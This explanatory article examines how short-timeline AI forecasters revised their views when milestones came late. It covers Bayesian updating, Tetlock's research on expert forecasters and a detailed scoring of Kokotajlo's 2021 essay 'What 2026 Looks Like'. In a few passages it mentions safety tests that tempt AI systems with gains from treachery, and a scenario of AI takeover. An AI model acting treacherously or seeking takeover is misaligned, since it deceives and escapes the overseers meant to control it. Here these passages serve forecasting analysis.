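# How short-timeline AI forecasters revised their views when predicted milestones came late

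## What counts as keeping to a forecast when a milestone is late

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and they differ by decades. Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts within a few years, while others who follow the same research don't expect it until the middle of the century or later. Short-timeline forecasters are those who put a large probability on AI matching top human experts within about a decade. Several of them have published dated predictions, and as of December 2026 enough of those dates have passed to check how they responded when a milestone came late.

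The best documented of these forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. Both worked on AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, and Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. Neither started out with a short timeline. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was as likely as not. Kokotajlo's date was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 at the end of that year. The oldest figures are rough (the 2070 date is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040), but every listed revision up to the end of 2024 moved the date earlier. It was not yet clear whether the two men would move their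 dates later as readily.

Whether a forecaster has kept to a forecast matters because other people plan around the dates. One commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that most people should focus on short timelines, where work has more leverage because fewer people do it, less will have changed before it pays off, and worlds where AI comes soon are riskier. That advice also depends on giving short timelines a high enough probability. A missed milestone should generally lower that probability, and a forecaster who explains the miss away can leave readers planning around dates that are too early.

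AI sceptics have long faced a similar charge, that they redefine the test once a machine passes it. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then gave it less weight. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalled that when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news. The article cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade a skill to mere mechanism as soon as a machine has it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) were harsher in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, calling hypotheses that retreat before each new success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Some sceptics have a decent reply. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus could point to a "comprehension challenge" that he had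 proposed in 2014, well before any machine passed Turing's test, so his preference for it is not a retreat. But Marcus admits that nobody has ever fully implemented the challenge, so no machine has had the chance to pass it.

A short-timeline forecaster can protect a belief from a missed milestone by moving the date, or by loosening the criteria until something already achieved counts as the milestone. The same standard applies to sceptics, who can protect the opposite belief by tightening the criteria after a machine meets them. Moving a date isn't wrong in itself, since a forecaster who never did so would be ignoring evidence, but it is hard to tell an honest revision from an evasive one.

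### The terms of a forecast

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that should change beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. A benchmark score can serve as one only if rival views give it different probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so a slow year on FrontierMath counts against their view. But the score can't distinguish them from someone who expects the same gains and still has a long timeline, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for general ability. Epoch AI saw a crucial difference of this sort between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

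The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. People often confuse the two. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread over later decades. The mode is 2027 and the median falls late in 2029. If a newspaper reported the mode one year and the median the next, the forecaster would seem to have pushed the date back two years, even though the forecast hadn't changed. The AI Futures Project complained of nearly this mistake after several outlets compared the modal year from AI 2027 with medians from a later model.

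Forecasters who build models also distinguish the model's output from their own beliefs. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's own final probabilities, after adjusting the model's output for whatever it may have left out. In April 2025 the two versions of the AI 2027 timeline model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for the possibility that the model was flawed or incomplete. Such an adjustment is sensible, but it gives a forecaster two numbers to point to afterwards, and only the all-things-considered one is a prediction about the world.

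These forecasts repeatedly use two measurements, time horizon and uplift. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so programmers with a coding uplift of 2 finish in one day what would otherwise take two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI 2027 authors, added coding uplift as a basis for forecasting the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They added it because they know much better what uplift that milestone implies than what time horizon.

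### Five questions for every case

Most disputes about whether a forecaster "got it wrong" run several complaints together. Five questions pull them apart:

1. Did the forecaster state the standard beforehand?
2. Did the forecaster admit the miss?
3. Did belief move in the right direction, and by a fitting amount?
4. Did the definitions stay fixed?
5. Did the forecaster treat surprises in both directions alike?

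A standard stated beforehand needs a date, an event and preferably a probability. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper on forecasting contests, explains that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9 depending on context, so hardly any outcome contradicts it. Admitting a miss is also different from revising a forecast. A forecaster can publish a later date without mentioning the earlier one, or admit an error without changing anything.

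AI forecasts are hard to compare over time because their definitions change, often without any bad faith. The AI Futures Project's list of Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians includes a November 2020 statement about a "point of no return" and a November 2023 estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The group's current working definition appears stricter: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. There is a fair case for putting all of these on one curve, but a shift of a year or two between entries could come from the wording alone. Changing a definition or measure is acceptable if the forecaster announces the change and also shows the forecast under the old one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does something like this by presenting the uplift-based version of the model alongside other methods.

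### How far a miss should move a forecaster

"A fitting amount" has an exact meaning if the forecaster has supplied the numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is either fast (advanced AI within a few years) or slow, and gives the fast world a 40% chance. They think a signpost has a 70% chance of appearing by the end of the year in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. It does not appear by then.

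In the fast world a failure had probability 0.3, and in the slow world 0.8. Bayes' rule weighs each world by how well it predicted what happened:

P(fast | no signpost) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20

So the probability of the fast world falls from 40% to 20%. A forecaster who lowers it only to 38% has moved in the right direction, but too little to keep to the forecast. One who rules out the fast world has overreacted, because the milestone would be late 30% of the time even in that world.

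Had the signpost appeared, the same sum would have given 0.28 / 0.40, or 70%. The forecaster had beforehand given the signpost a 40% chance of appearing, and a 40% chance of gaining 30 points exactly offsets a 60% chance of losing 20. Treating surprises alike is therefore a matter of arithmetic as well as fairness. Someone who rises to 70% after a success but stays at 40% after a failure will hold an average belief of 52% after the deadline, a 12-point rise that no evidence supports.

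The example also shows how a forecaster can benefit from revising the standard after a miss. Suppose the forecaster misremembers having given the signpost a 50% chance in the fast world, when the original figure was 70%. The probability of the fast world then falls to about 29% instead of 20%, which avoids nearly half the drop. Nobody could detect the error unless the 70% figure had been published.

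### Why a median can slip without a surprise

Some movement in a forecast comes only from the passage of time. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 thinks AGI has about a 13% chance of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after five years is 0.87^5, or about one half, so the forecaster's median arrival date is the start of 2030. If a year passes without AGI, which the forecaster thought 87% likely, the chance for each coming year is still 13%. The median is still five years away, so it moves to the start of 2031. Each further year without AGI moves it one year later.

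The forecaster has been entirely consistent, even though to an outsider the technology seems to be always five years away. How far the median slips depends on the shape of the forecast, as four forecasts with the same starting median show.

| Shape of the forecast at the start of 2025 | Chance of arrival during 2025 | Median at first | Median after one uneventful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail: chance of waiting more than t years is 5/(5 + t) | 17% | start of 2030 | start of 2032 |
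| Constant yearly chance | 13% | start of 2030 | start of 2031 |
| Spread evenly over ten years | 10% | start of 2030 | middle of 2030 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 months | 0.4% | start of 2030 | start of 2030, a few days later |

The more peaked the forecast, the less it slips at first, because the forecaster didn't expect the milestone in the early years. With the bell curve, four years of waiting move the median by only about six months. With the long-tailed forecast, the median moves later by more than a year for each year that passes. That forecast suits someone who is unsure of the yearly chance and treats each uneventful year as mild evidence that the chance is low.

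A forecaster may change their mind without their median moving. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Under a constant yearly chance of AGI, two years of waiting should have moved it to 2029. Either the forecast was quite concentrated around 2027, or the news of those two years favored an early arrival strongly enough to offset the delay, and the medians alone don't show which.

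A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance and a five-year median can keep moving the median date back without changing the forecast, but a long enough wait is evidence against the forecast itself. It gives a 25% probability of still waiting after ten years, and about 6% after twenty. A rival forecast of 2% a year gives the twenty-year wait a probability of 67%, more than ten times as high.

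### How experts explain failed predictions

The largest body of evidence on what forecasters do after a miss comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had watched advisers on the left and the right rationalise their wrong predictions about Gorbachev and the Soviet Union. To study this, he collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years and reported on them in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he compared the situation to an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people never correct their views, whatever the result.

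In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored their calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field. They barely beat a rule that gave every outcome 33%, and they did worse than simple algorithms that extrapolated from the recent past.

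Better and worse forecasters did differ in their style of thinking. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea everywhere hedgehogs, and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. When a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule prescribed and hedgehogs about 19%. In the worked example, Bayes' rule prescribes a fall from 40% to 20%, but a typical fox would stop at about 28% and a typical hedgehog at about 36%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which Tetlock noted makes it hard to persuade them that they were wrong.

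Another result is relevant to people who forecast by writing scenarios, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Tetlock had some experts split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed branches and give each a probability. Collins reports that the probabilities, which should have summed to 1, summed to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes, who were otherwise the best forecasters. Imagining the steps in detail had made every path look more likely.

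Tetlock called the arguments that experts used to keep a theory after its prediction failed "belief-system defences". An expert might say that the event would still happen, only later, or that it almost happened. An expert might also say that an outside shock had intervened that no theory of politics could be expected to cover, or that the conditions attached to the prediction were never met. Others said they had made the right mistake, since it was better to err on the side of caution. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for the result to mean much, and Collins notes that forecasters who had begun the study confident of their skill sounded by the end like radical sceptics about forecasting itself.

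None of these is a fallacy. A prediction can be off on timing, and the Bayesian example can be extended to show how much credit that deserves. Suppose the signpost has a 0.2 chance of arriving in the year after the deadline in the fast world, and a 0.3 chance in the slow world. If it arrives that year, the probability of the fast world rises from 20% to about 31%, but not back to 40%, because lateness is more typical of the slow world. If that year also passes without it, the probability falls to about 12%. Either way, the fast world ends up less likely than it was before the missed deadline, and a forecaster who claims to have been off on timing should be willing to name the next date.

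"Almost right" is a good defence when the milestone is a threshold on a continuous quantity. If the forecast was 85% and a model scores 84%, the result is hardly evidence against the forecast, and a grader who records only "missed" throws information away. Tetlock's experts were suspect because they used this defence selectively. They often used it for their own forecasts, but almost none proposed excusing a rival whose predicted event had also nearly happened.

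An outside shock excuses a forecast to the extent that the forecaster made it conditional on no such shock occurring. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments imposed a long pause, a resulting delay would not count against them. Such a condition makes the forecast less useful for predicting when the milestone will actually arrive. People can also disagree afterwards about whether a delay came from a shock or from ordinary setbacks that a good forecast should have included.

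The defence that it is safer to predict too early than too late has some merit for AI, because a late warning may do far more harm than an early one. But while this justifies preparing for an early date, it doesn't make that date more likely. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores for experts who had deliberately erred on the side of caution, but no adjustment eliminated the gap between hedgehogs' and foxes' scores.

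Some hedgehogs also protested that the study was too short and that the major trends would eventually prove them right. That could have been true of any single expert, but Collins answers that the hedgehogs held opposed ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. The same applies to Lifland and Erdil, because a median in the early 2030s and a wait of several decades cannot both turn out to be right.

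## "What 2026 Looks Like" and its scores

Kokotajlo (2021) posted *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years, on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay's reputation gives *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) part of its authority, and *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed its scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote of the 2021 essay that "He got it all right", then immediately gave the exceptions. The essay makes dozens of predictions for specific years. Several failed, so it is the earliest good opportunity to see how Kokotajlo responds to a failed prediction.

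### A history written one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on short fictional futures. He drafted a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most stories about the future do. He also thought arguments about AI were too abstract and had too few dates and numbers. The method required him to make a lot up, and at several points he kept something that struck him as implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story, and he told critics who might hold this against him to produce an equally detailed but more accurate story of their own from 2021.

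The original title ended with "(Daniel's median future)", and a copy he posted on another forum still has those words in its title. He uses "median" loosely. The text describes something closer to a mode, the most plausible detailed path he could find, though perhaps still quite an unlikely one.

"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that in 2022 the big companies would replace GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, with models that also learned from images and video. The companies would tune these models into chatbots that people enjoyed but intellectuals thought shallow. Programmers would start to build "bureaucracies", chains of model calls in which one call does a small job, such as comparing prices, and passes the result to another. These wouldn't be very useful yet.

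"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that AI hype would be "insane" in 2023. The largest models would have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and earn that back within a year or so. Most of the new apps wouldn't work. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk would expect some point of no return by 2030.

The 2024 entry predicts a lull in which companies would train no substantially bigger models, and the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Hype would fade, new factories would begin to relieve the chip shortage, and the United States and China would fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. The entry's darkest predictions are about propaganda. AI would boost much of the political content on social media, and campaigns would train models on polling data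 to find out which articles shifted opinion.

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and betray alliances. Developers would stop trying to make models bigger and work on "making them run longer" before they answer. In 2026 the same techniques would produce AI assistants that finally worked. Stock markets would go "crazy" over them, though world economic growth would not yet speed up. There would be another chip shortage. The internet would have split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda: the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Chatbots would talk at length about their feelings, in whatever way they had been trained to.

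The essay gives no date for AGI. In a comment beneath it soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said his median when he wrote the essay had been "something like 2029". He also described an unfinished draft in which AI takes over in 2027 and the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, follows by 2029 at the latest. He was recalling this more than a year later, so it doesn't count as a forecast stated in advance, though the 2029 median does fall between those recorded for him in 2020 and 2022.

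He wanted the 2029 median on record because he suspected that readers with timelines of twenty years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing what it implied. He thought that if the world reached the 2026 he described, AI takeover would be close. If he is right, the essay's correct predictions are evidence for short timelines as well as for his skill. But those readers had expected much the same five years and still thought AGI was decades away, so the correct predictions do little to show whether their view or his is right.

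### The grading of February 2025

The only scored assessment is *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which a LessWrong user posted on 24 February 2025. The grader went through the entries for 2022, 2023 and 2024, noted anything that amounted to a meaningful prediction, and scored each one twice. Correctness ran from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty ran from 1 to 5:

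- 1: people already generally knew it
- 2: experts agreed on it
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Both scales came from Arb, a research group that had used them to grade famous futurists. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relying mostly on intuition and doing a quick web search when unsure.

| Entry | Wholly right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness |
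|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row and last column here are calculated from the grader's yearly counts, and they differ from what the grader published. The published totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which, with the 19, add up to 33 predictions, not 35. Elsewhere in the post, the grader reports finding 33 by hand before a language model found two more. Perhaps the grader added those two to the yearly counts but forgot to update the totals. A commenter noticed the error but concluded that the total should be 37, which is also wrong.

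The published mean correctness of 1.43 doesn't match the counts either. Nineteen predictions at 2 points and nine at 1 point total 47 points, which gives a mean of 1.34 across 35 predictions. A mean of 1.43 would require 50 points. These errors are small, and none changes the main result that 19 of the 35 predictions (54%) were wholly right. The grader had not expected more than half to be wholly right, because Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one way things might go.

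The grader found three predictions especially impressive: that revenue would repay training costs within about a year, that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two that seemed furthest off were that hype would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease.

The grader also multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score, which averaged 3.37 out of 10. Dividing that by the mean correctness gives the predictions' average difficulty, weighted by correctness, which is about 2.4 using the published mean and 2.5 using the corrected one. On average, then, the points came from claims somewhere between expert consensus and speculation in line with the trend. Every prediction the grader marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo did best where he stayed close to what specialists already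 thought, as most forecasters would, so the 54% shouldn't be taken as the success rate of his bolder claims.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores came from an hour of work by one person, which is a thin basis for a reputation, and that person did not work entirely alone. After a first pass, the grader showed the scores to Lifland, who was then a colleague of Kokotajlo's, and afterwards changed several of the correctness marks. Lifland and Kokotajlo published AI 2027 together less than six weeks later. The grader disclosed all this, adding that Lifland hadn't reviewed every prediction and didn't endorse every score, but didn't state in the post whether the changes raised or lowered the scores.

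Vague sentences are a bigger problem, because "The hype is building" counts as one prediction, just as a figure for training compute does. Other claims are hard to reconcile. The essay puts the largest models at half a trillion parameters in 2023, with nothing substantially bigger in 2024, but describes them as "trillions of parameters big already" in 2025. A lenient grader can choose whichever figure turned out to be more accurate.

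Readers have disagreed about some of the most prominent predictions. The grader ranked the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the three best. But when the magazine Asterisk interviewed Kokotajlo in 2026, the interviewer listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this. The grader ranked the prediction that hype would fade among the two worst, but a commenter thought it "completely on the money". Reversing both marks would leave the total at 19 of 35, so the total may be more reliable than the individual marks.

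Even the prediction about compute, which gave a specific figure, was hard to check. The grader first supported it with a model trained on 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the predicted amount. After a commenter pointed out that xAI had trained Grok-2 in 2024 with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the grader used that example instead. It is much closer, but the prediction was about the largest training run of the year, and Grok-2 only shows that the largest run used at least that much compute.

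The closest thing to a second grading came from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, which the grader had extract and score the predictions for 2022 and 2023 without web access. It extracted 29 predictions, of which the grader accepted 23 as valid. Its correctness scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average, on a scale spanning two points. The grader attributed much of this gap to facts that the model couldn't look up, so the gap is weak evidence of which scores were right. The model also found two predictions that the grader had missed, which shows that even the number of predictions depends on who reads the essay.

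Difficulty scores are especially prone to hindsight bias. A grader in 2025 had to judge how surprising a claim would have seemed in August 2021, after three years in which chatbots had become ordinary. Hindsight could lower the score, because events that have happened look obvious, or raise it, if the grader has forgotten how much specialists already expected.

The share of predictions graded wholly right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader expected accuracy to decline as the predictions looked further ahead. But the 2024 entry also covers politics and society far more, and the grader thought the social claims had generally done worse than the technical ones. The yearly totals don't show how much of the decline came from each factor.

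For comparison, the grader quoted Arb's scores for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. The grader called the comparison somewhat unfair, but that understates the problem. Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, while the graded parts of Kokotajlo's essay looked ahead less than three and a half years. Asimov's points also came from harder predictions, with a weighted difficulty of about 3.0 by the same division. A more useful comparison would be with an equally detailed account of 2022–2024 that someone else wrote in the summer of 2021, but nobody has scored one.

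A few failures don't discredit a scenario. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each of 35 independent claims should expect 28 to come true, but the chance that all 35 do is 0.8^35, or about 1 in 2,500. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to his claims, so we can't tell whether 19 was more or fewer than he should have expected. His claims also aren't independent, because he wrote each year assuming that the previous ones had gone as described. Once AI propaganda failed to take over in 2024, the divided internet he described for 2026 was unlikely.

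### What Kokotajlo conceded

In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) took Kokotajlo through the essay year by year. Kokotajlo thought that reality had stayed closer to the story than even he had expected, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He was blunt about some of the failures but not others.

He was bluntest about games. In the essay, developers join a language model to the game-playing systems of the 2010s, train the combination on Diplomacy against large numbers of human players, and then use the same technique to build assistants. "But that was totally wrong," he told Collier. Companies had instead built custom training environments out of mathematics, coding and web-research problems. He had also imagined assistants that would keep people company in video games. He now thinks he should have done more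 "napkin math", since processing a game's images is expensive and the feature would bring in little money. He had already made a similar admission in February 2025, early in the period in question, when someone asked under the LessWrong grading what he would change in the entries for 2025 and 2026. He answered that he would put less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a training method.

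Kokotajlo became firmer in judging that his prediction of a divided internet had failed. In the essay, the Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system. In February 2025 he wrote that this "totally didn't happen", but suggested, half in jest, that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's creation of Truth Social might put things "basically on track", though he acknowledged that Twitter still had many left-wing users. By the time of the interview, he said plainly that the prediction had failed, but that he would have claimed a success if the split between X and its rival Bluesky had gone much further. The prediction failed because he had assumed in 2021 that technology companies would keep using moderation to favour the left, and that conservatives would build their own services in response. Instead the companies grew more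 neutral, and some came to support Trump.

He wavered on propaganda. He first wrote, "I think I basically missed this," and said it had happened less than he had feared. Later he said that his error bars were huge, and that the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. He argued that the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, and that a company that wanted to tilt a chatbot's politics would do it too subtly for outsiders to notice, though he didn't think companies were doing this. He concluded that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", but that it remained uncertain.

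It is uncertain how much hidden influence AI propaganda has had, but the 2021 essay also predicted effects that anyone could see. By 2026, various countries would have passed patchy laws against AI propaganda, most people would keep to one ideological territory online, and Americans would be calling it a miracle that they had avoided civil war. Kokotajlo has completely abandoned the prediction about ideological territories. When the visible effects of a hidden cause don't appear, the cause becomes less likely, so "probably just wrong" is a better summary than "huge error bars". Even Alexander, his co-author, wrote that a rise in AI-generated propaganda "failed to materialize".

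The other hedged concession concerned chip factories. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build them, but said that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". That is true of his phrase "lots of new fabs", but his related prediction is easier to judge. He wrote that the chip shortage would start to ease in 2024 because the industry had had time to build. According to Collier, it got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory. The LessWrong grader counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none seemed able to make the most advanced kind.

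Collier asked whether this reflected a general tendency among people with short timelines to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said that he used to believe so but now considered it a myth because of better data. He first cited chatbots, which had spread faster than he predicted. When Collier replied that the question was about physical things, not adoption, Kokotajlo pointed out that he had never forecast humanoid robots everywhere and had written that self-driving cars weren't coming soon. That is a fair defence against the charge of general bias, but the factories were the essay's main forecast about large-scale construction, and that forecast was too fast.

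Soon after ChatGPT's release, a reader disputed the 2022 entry's claim that GPT-3 was obsolete, saying it wasn't quite, and suggested that Kokotajlo lengthen his timelines slightly. Kokotajlo defended the word "obsolete", but volunteered that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be "somewhat better" than the ones available. In the same discussion he wrote that his timelines had shortened since 2021, and that most of the change came from public information. Shortening them could be reasonable if other news outweighed the disappointment. But he never stated how likely he had thought better models were, so nobody can calculate how much their absence should have affected his timelines.

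### Early, late and never

Sorting the misses by timing shows that they weren't all in the direction a critic of short timelines might expect.

| Timing | Prediction | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022, with a qualification |
| Early | Chip export controls against China | 2024 | Late 2022 |
| Early | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users | 2026 | Already billions, according to Kokotajlo |
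| Late | Models somewhat better than the first ChatGPT | 2022 | Not publicly available by December 2022 |
| Late | New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| Late, perhaps never | Mass AI propaganda | 2024 to 2026 | Much less than predicted, as far as anyone can see |
| Never | Political camps with separate internets | 2026 | A few rival platforms, but no division |
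| Never | Games as the route to useful agents | 2025 | Companies trained agents on other tasks |
| Never | "Harris' election", mentioned in passing | 2024 | Donald Trump won |

Export controls are a borderline case. Alexander counts them as an error because the United States imposed them in late 2022. But the essay says only that a chip battle was under way in 2024, which is true, so a lenient grader could mark that sentence correct.

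The Diplomacy result came from a system called Cicero. Kokotajlo recalled to Collier that it played as well as humans only while they didn't know it was an AI. He thought its makers had kept it anonymous because players who knew might talk it into giving away its resources. In the essay, Diplomacy mattered because it would yield a general recipe for agents, but Cicero arrived three years early without that recipe. Kokotajlo commented soon afterwards that it had happened faster than he expected but in a less generalisable way, "so whatever". He didn't claim the early arrival as proof that everything was ahead of schedule.

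In *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over everyone else), Nardo (2026) reviewed all of "What 2026 Looks Like" in December 2026 and concluded that the technical forecasts had held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. Nardo's explanation is that anyone willing to take trend lines seriously in 2021 could forecast capabilities, whereas no trend line shows how voters or governments will react.

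The essay supports this, but with fewer independent cases than Nardo's list suggests. The four failed predictions on that list are that propaganda would surge, the internet would split into separate internets, people would be sorted into bubbles, and AI would shift political views. All four belong to one storyline and could have come from a single mistaken assumption about how powerful AI persuasion would be. Kokotajlo's geopolitical forecast of a chip battle came true sooner than he had said, while his technical forecast of a route from games to agents failed.

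### The entries for 2025 and 2026

The LessWrong grader stopped at 2024, and nobody appears to have published scores for the last two entries. Collier and Nardo discuss those entries but do not score them. Several of the entries' clearest statements can still be compared with what happened.

Kokotajlo's claim that developers in 2025 would care more about longer thinking than about bigger models looks right. The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, is that no leading company had conducted a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group stresses that it is very uncertain, because companies keep the sizes of their training runs secret.

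Kokotajlo was much too cautious about training efficiency. He wrote that by 2025 better training methods would cut the computation needed for a giant model to a tenth of its 2020 level, a gain of about 58% a year. He had started from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast and assumed somewhat faster progress. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a later review by Alexander, which put the true rate at 200% a year against Cotra's 30%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 4 and 200% to a factor of 243. If the 200% figure is right, Kokotajlo's factor of 10 was closer than Cotra's but still too low by a factor of more than 20.

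The essay also predicted that in 2025 safety researchers would set traps in which an AI could gain by treachery, and then argue over confusing results. Collier said that this had certainly happened a lot. In the essay, researchers discount the alarming results because people can get the same AIs to say almost anything, such as that Islam is true. Kokotajlo briefly tried to get ChatGPT to say this and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. A smaller prediction, that an AI would turn out to have written most of a popular LessWrong post, seems to have failed, since neither Kokotajlo nor Collier could remember a case.

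The best-known line of the 2026 entry is "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and Kokotajlo told Collier that he felt pretty good about it. The timing was close. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the first reasoning models were much better at mathematics and coding but couldn't be relied on to book a flight or organise an event, and many people saw this changing around January 2026. Revenue was also high by September, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making about $65 billion a year, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

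But Kokotajlo had also written that "all the things" people in 2021 dreamed of doing with GPT-3 would now work, and that goes too far. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) revisited some forecasts from January. Each paired a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year with a harder one at about 20%. One task was to plan a child's birthday party from start to finish. Cotra's verdict was "unclear". Every component seemed to exist, but nobody had shown an agent doing it, possibly because the setup would take more trouble and money than a party is worth.

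Kokotajlo correctly predicted that the new products would not yet have accelerated world economic growth. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Kokotajlo also predicted a chip shortage in 2026, and there is one, but he expected one shortage to end in 2024 and another to start in 2026, and the first never ended. A grader who looked only at 2026 would mark the shortage prediction correct, but might not after reading the two entries together.

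AI companions for video games have not become the feature he imagined. He wrote only that an avatar would play "some set" of games, but in the story a version that can play more of them comes out every month. In November 2026, Erdil was still forecasting an AI that can beat any game on the Steam store for the following year, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

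The passage on chatbots' feelings is the hardest to judge. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would at first have their chatbots deny any feelings, that users would find this boring, and that market pressure would produce chatbots with more interesting things to say about themselves. Nardo lists the passage among the successes, but Kokotajlo called it "partly right, partly wrong". The blanket denials came first and did not last, but he now thinks he gave market forces too much weight. Collier argued that Anthropic and xAI had shaped their chatbots' characters out of conviction. Kokotajlo answered that the market could still reward one approach and lead other companies to copy it.

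Collier's last question was how much the essay's record should make readers trust AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo replied. The essay covers the steps from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing, and then to agents. AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead but has to get more steps right, including entirely new kinds of AI system and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo stopped the 2021 story just before that point because he found the takeover difficult to write, so the essay's score doesn't measure how well he can forecast events from that point on.

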